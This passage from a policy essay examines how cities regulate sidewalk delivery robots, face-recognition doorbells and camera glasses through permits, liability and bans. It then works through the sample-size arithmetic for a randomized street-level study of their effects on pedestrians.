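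Manufacturers could recover some of these benefits by having the software measure a face only after the visitor does something, such as holding down the bell for three seconds. Relatives would soon learn to do this, and couriers could ring normally without having their faces measured. The feature would be much less useful to owners who want to know about people who don't ring, which may be why the big manufacturers sell doorbells that measure faces without any action by the visitor.

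### Permits, caps and fees for robots

Delivery robots are easier to regulate because they need public sidewalks. The first benefit of a permit system is that the city knows who is operating them. Restaurant Business reported that some councillors in Glendale, California, did not know where the robots there had come from, how many there were or who operated them. One councillor had recently seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking a wheelchair ramp.

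West Hollywood, a small city surrounded by Los Angeles and Beverly Hills, has gone further than most. Robots have operated there since 2020. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports that the first licence agreement contained no penalties. An ordinance creating a new chapter of the municipal code for delivery robots was on the council's agenda for adoption in December 2025 (City of West Hollywood (2025)), and the new programme began on 1 January 2026. It has these terms:

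- Operators pay annual fees.
- They pay penalties if a robot breaks disability access rules or leaves its permitted area.
- The two companies, Serve and Coco, share advertising revenue with the city at $4 per robot per day.
- All of this money goes into a fund for making sidewalks more accessible.

The city expects to raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year. Advertising at four dollars a day would bring in $1,460 a year per robot, so 27 to 55 robots would raise that much from advertising alone. If a kerb ramp costs $10,000, the fund would pay for four to eight a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the companies work with an app for blind and partially sighted residents, and that the robots can report obstacles to it as they find them.

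This is only partly the tax Pigou had in mind. If someone's time is worth $20 an hour, two seconds spent stepping around a robot cost about a cent, so $4 would cover some 360 such steps a day, which is probably more than enough. But the most serious harms come from rare events, such as a robot blocking a ramp, and a flat payment gives the operator no reason to prevent those. The penalties do give the operator a reason, if somebody detects the violation. According to LAist's *Delivery bots*, Los Angeles is considering replacing its flat permit fee with a fee per trip, which would at least rise with use.

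Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can also redistribute gains and pay for regulation, even when it does not change what companies do. West Hollywood's fund works well as redistribution, because wheelchair users, who have the most to lose from robots, also benefit most from ramps. But the fund also gives the city a reason to want more robots, since money from robots pays for its sidewalk repairs.

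Miami Today describes an ordinance with a lower permit fee, $100 per robot per year. Robots must yield to pedestrians, travel no faster than 8 miles per hour, and not stand idle on a sidewalk for more than 30 minutes unless they are making a delivery. But a robot that yields can still block a narrow path, so a permit could also set a minimum sidewalk width. The co-founder of Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, told Next City that robots should not use sidewalks where they cannot pass a wheelchair, but he declined to give a minimum width.

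The Arizona campus study supports rules on where robots can go over caps on how many there are. There were no encounters on a wide, crowded path without junctions, so keeping robots off narrow paths and busy junctions would reduce problems more than a citywide cap. A limit per block would also help prevent jams like the one in Chicago, where several robots rerouted at once. According to Hoodline (2026), Chicago's aldermen have capped or halted further expansion.

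Cities have little good evidence on whether any of these rules help pedestrians. Los Angeles has rules on insurance, speed, accessibility, hours, fleet size and data sharing, but has not reassessed their outcomes or the fees since adopting them (City of Los Angeles, 2025). Officials often count complaints instead. By February 2024, West Hollywood's delivery robot pilot had logged more than 31,000 deliveries and only seven complaints, a record that WEHOonline (2024) contrasted with residents' testimony and videos. Even if each delivery made only one person step aside, only about one in 4,400 of those people complained. At the city's Disabilities Advisory Board, a speaker urged West Hollywood to end the pilot because of access barriers (City of West Hollywood). Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, also reports few complaints.

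Some permits require companies to share data as well as pay. Washington, D.C., requires Robot.com to share what its robots record about sidewalks, and the company says it collected about 35,000 data points last year. But Next City found that cities do not appear to be using such data to improve access, except in Venice, Los Angeles, where Coco's routing data helped place three kerb ramps.

### Making companies pay for harm

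Liability makes whoever causes an injury pay for it, so it gives companies a reason to prevent injuries without telling them how. It works best when one robot injures one person in a single event. In October 2025, an Uber Eats delivery robot hit a cyclist in Jersey City, causing a concussion and a broken collarbone. According to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center, the robot appeared to leave the scene until a bystander stopped it. The centre says it is unclear who is responsible when a robot's safety systems fail, and that incidents are reported inconsistently.

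These gaps weaken the incentive. Suppose a better sensor would prevent one $100,000 injury a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots, making it worth up to $100 a year per robot. If only one victim in four can identify the operator and win a claim, the sensor saves the operator an average of $25 a year per robot, so the operator will not pay more than that for it. Cities can narrow the gap by requiring a visible number on every robot, prompt collision reports, and insurance, which Los Angeles already requires.

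Liability does far less about small harms. Nobody will sue over a lifted bag, and the doorbell suits show how hard it is for a bystander to prove that a camera scanned her. One solution is to set fixed damages, as Illinois does. Another is to let an organisation sue, so that no individual has to prove her own case. In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations has sued the company that sells the Ray-Ban camera glasses and started proceedings against Meta, according to the trade news site iBusiness. The Ray-Ban case concerns notices in online sales, so winning it might do little for bystanders.

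Too much liability can also do harm. A company that must pay for every collision, even when a careless cyclist is at fault, may leave a city where its robots would have replaced more dangerous car trips. Insurance is also harder for small operators to afford than for large ones.

### Bans and what they would take away

Much of the appeal of bans is that they don't depend on anyone noticing a light or counting encounters. Germany already prohibits disguised recording devices, and in 2017 the Federal Network Agency used that prohibition against Cayla, an internet-connected doll. HateAid, the campaign group that published *Big Brother is watching* (2026), has filed a criminal complaint against Meta and wants a German sales ban on the second-generation Ray-Ban glasses. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reports that Hamburg's commissioner thinks an outright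 ban could be possible.

A ban would help bystanders most if no other device could replace the banned one. People can still film strangers with a phone, though it is harder to do unnoticed. A sales ban also leaves the glasses people already own in use. Bans limited to particular places or jobs take less away from users. Nicolaus reports that the US immigration agency ICE forbade its officers to wear the glasses after some did so on operations. A swimming pool or a clinic could make a similar rule.

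A general ban on the glasses would hurt blind and partially sighted people the most, because the glasses can read menus and signs aloud while leaving both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. In July 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland, according to PPC Land. The donation doesn't show how much the glasses help, and it brings Meta good publicity, but there is no reason to doubt that many blind people want them.

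Hamburg's regulators judge possible exceptions case by case, which is of limited use to someone who needs to know today whether she may wear her glasses on the bus. A law could exempt blind wearers outright. If one wearer in 50 were blind, a ban with that exemption would still remove 98% of the glasses from the street. But the mass market pays for much of the development, and a company that could sell only to blind customers might raise the price or stop selling the glasses. Requiring a reliable light on every pair would avoid this problem, so it seems worth trying before a ban.

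The same question arises with robots. The pedestrian charity Living Streets wants them off British pavements. But in four American cities, Coco's robots pass information about blocked sidewalks to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. A blind pedestrian may be better off if the app helps her avoid ten badly parked scooters and she has to get round one robot, but nobody has counted how many obstacles the app helps people avoid or how many robots they have to get round.

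Glendale shows how a city can use a temporary ban on sidewalk robots to learn about their effects. Hoodline reports that the city council voted in April 2026 to reinstate a moratorium because it needed time to work out how to regulate the robots, while LAist describes a request for staff to draft both a pause and a set of rules. A pause produces useful evidence only if somebody measures conditions on the sidewalks while the robots are away and again after they return.

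### Measuring an effect on a street

The best way to find out how a product affects bystanders is to introduce it on randomly chosen streets first. Researchers count passers-by on every street, the company launches the product on half of them, and researchers count again on every street. The company can then expand to the rest, so it loses only some time.

Companies already expand in stages. *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Serve Robotics went from two Los Angeles neighbourhoods in 2023 to 40 in 2026. But Serve presumably began where it expected the most orders, so its early neighbourhoods probably differ from the later ones in other ways. Choosing by lottery among commercially suitable streets would have cost little and removed this problem.

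Researchers should also choose the outcome they will measure before the study starts. If it is the share of passers-by who stop to talk to someone, they have to define stopping, for example as standing still in conversation for at least ten seconds, and set the hours and months for counting. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes and report whichever one changed. At the usual 5% significance threshold, ten independent outcomes give a 40% chance of at least one apparent effect even if the robots have no effect (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

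Now suppose that 20% of passers-by stop to talk on an ordinary street, and that the robots reduce this to 18%. On a street with 2,000 passers-by a day, 40 fewer people would stop. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% level, researchers need:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82] / (0.20 − 0.18)²

This comes to about 6,000. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Small effects require large samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference makes the number four times as large.

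The formula assumes that each passer-by is independent of the others, but people on the same street are alike. A street with benches and a bakery has more conversations than one beside a main road, whatever the robots do. The intra-street correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between streets. With an average rate of 20%, even a correlation of 0.01 means that about a third of streets have a rate below 16% or above 24%. These differences are much larger than the two-point fall the researchers are looking for.

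To correct for this, they multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people counted on each street and r is the correlation. With 300 people per street and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.99. Each group then needs about 24,000 people instead of about 6,000. That is roughly 80 streets per group, or 160 for the whole study.

| Design | People counted per group | Streets per group |
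|---|---|---|
| 300 per street, correlation 0.01 | 24,000 | 80 |
| 3,000 per street, correlation 0.01 | 187,000 | 62 |
| 300 per street, correlation 0.05 | 96,000 | 320 |
| 300 per street, correlation 0.01, fall to 19% instead of 18% | 98,000 | 330 |
| 300 per street both before and after, correlation 0.01 | 26,000 | 44 |

Counting ten times as many people on each street saves only 18 streets, because the streets still differ from one another. Counting before and after works much better, since researchers can then account for the bakery street always having had more conversation. The figure of 44 streets in the last row was calculated assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the streets' underlying rates in the two periods. Nobody knows the true correlations for conversations on sidewalks, so a small pilot should estimate them first.

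If 60 people pass each hour, counting 300 takes five hours. Two counts on each of 88 streets would take a modest 880 hours and cost about $26,000 at $30 an hour. People with tally counters are better than cameras here, because a study of how people react to being watched should not put up more cameras. The researchers also need to count on neighbouring streets in case the conversations have only moved there, and to keep the two groups of streets far enough apart that robots from one do not enter the other.

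A study of this size would still miss some effects. If one passer-by in 100 uses a wheelchair, 24,000 people would include only 240 wheelchair users, enough to detect a fall from 20% to about 11% but not a smaller one. Researchers would learn more by following the journeys of a group of disabled residents for a year. A study of this size also could not detect the step model's lasting loss of 1 in 100, which here would be a fall from 20% to 19.8%. Detecting it would take more than 8,000 streets per group.

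### Who could run it

The British government is in the best position to run this study for robots. It already intends to examine the effect on pedestrians in the trials it plans through the Regulating for Growth Bill, Business Matters reports. Robots already operate in seven British towns and cities, according to Living Streets, and three more are about to join. Sixteen streets in each of the ten would make 160. The first seven would have to offer streets that robots have not reached yet, and local leaders, who will shape the trials, would have to agree to a lottery. If Living Streets and Deliveroo both approved the outcome measure in advance, neither could easily dismiss the result.

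American cities can make participation in a study a condition of a permit. West Hollywood's expected revenue would cover the counting, although the city has reserved that money for sidewalks. The city covers only about two square miles, so it probably has too few separate streets. It could join with neighbours such as Culver City, whose council approved a one-year pilot in August 2026 (Martin-Straw, 2026, *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*). A university could then draw the lots and publish the results whatever they showed.

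Doorbells are harder to study because only Ring and Google can switch face recognition on street by street, and both are defending lawsuits over it. The researchers would also need signs to tell passers-by when it was on, so they would be measuring the effect of the signs as well. A city that gives cameras away has more control. At ten to a block, Akron's 460 doorbells would have covered 46 randomly chosen blocks, just enough for one group in a study that counts people before and after. The city would also have had to find about as many blocks without cameras for comparison, and count the people on the blocks in both groups before handing out any doorbells.
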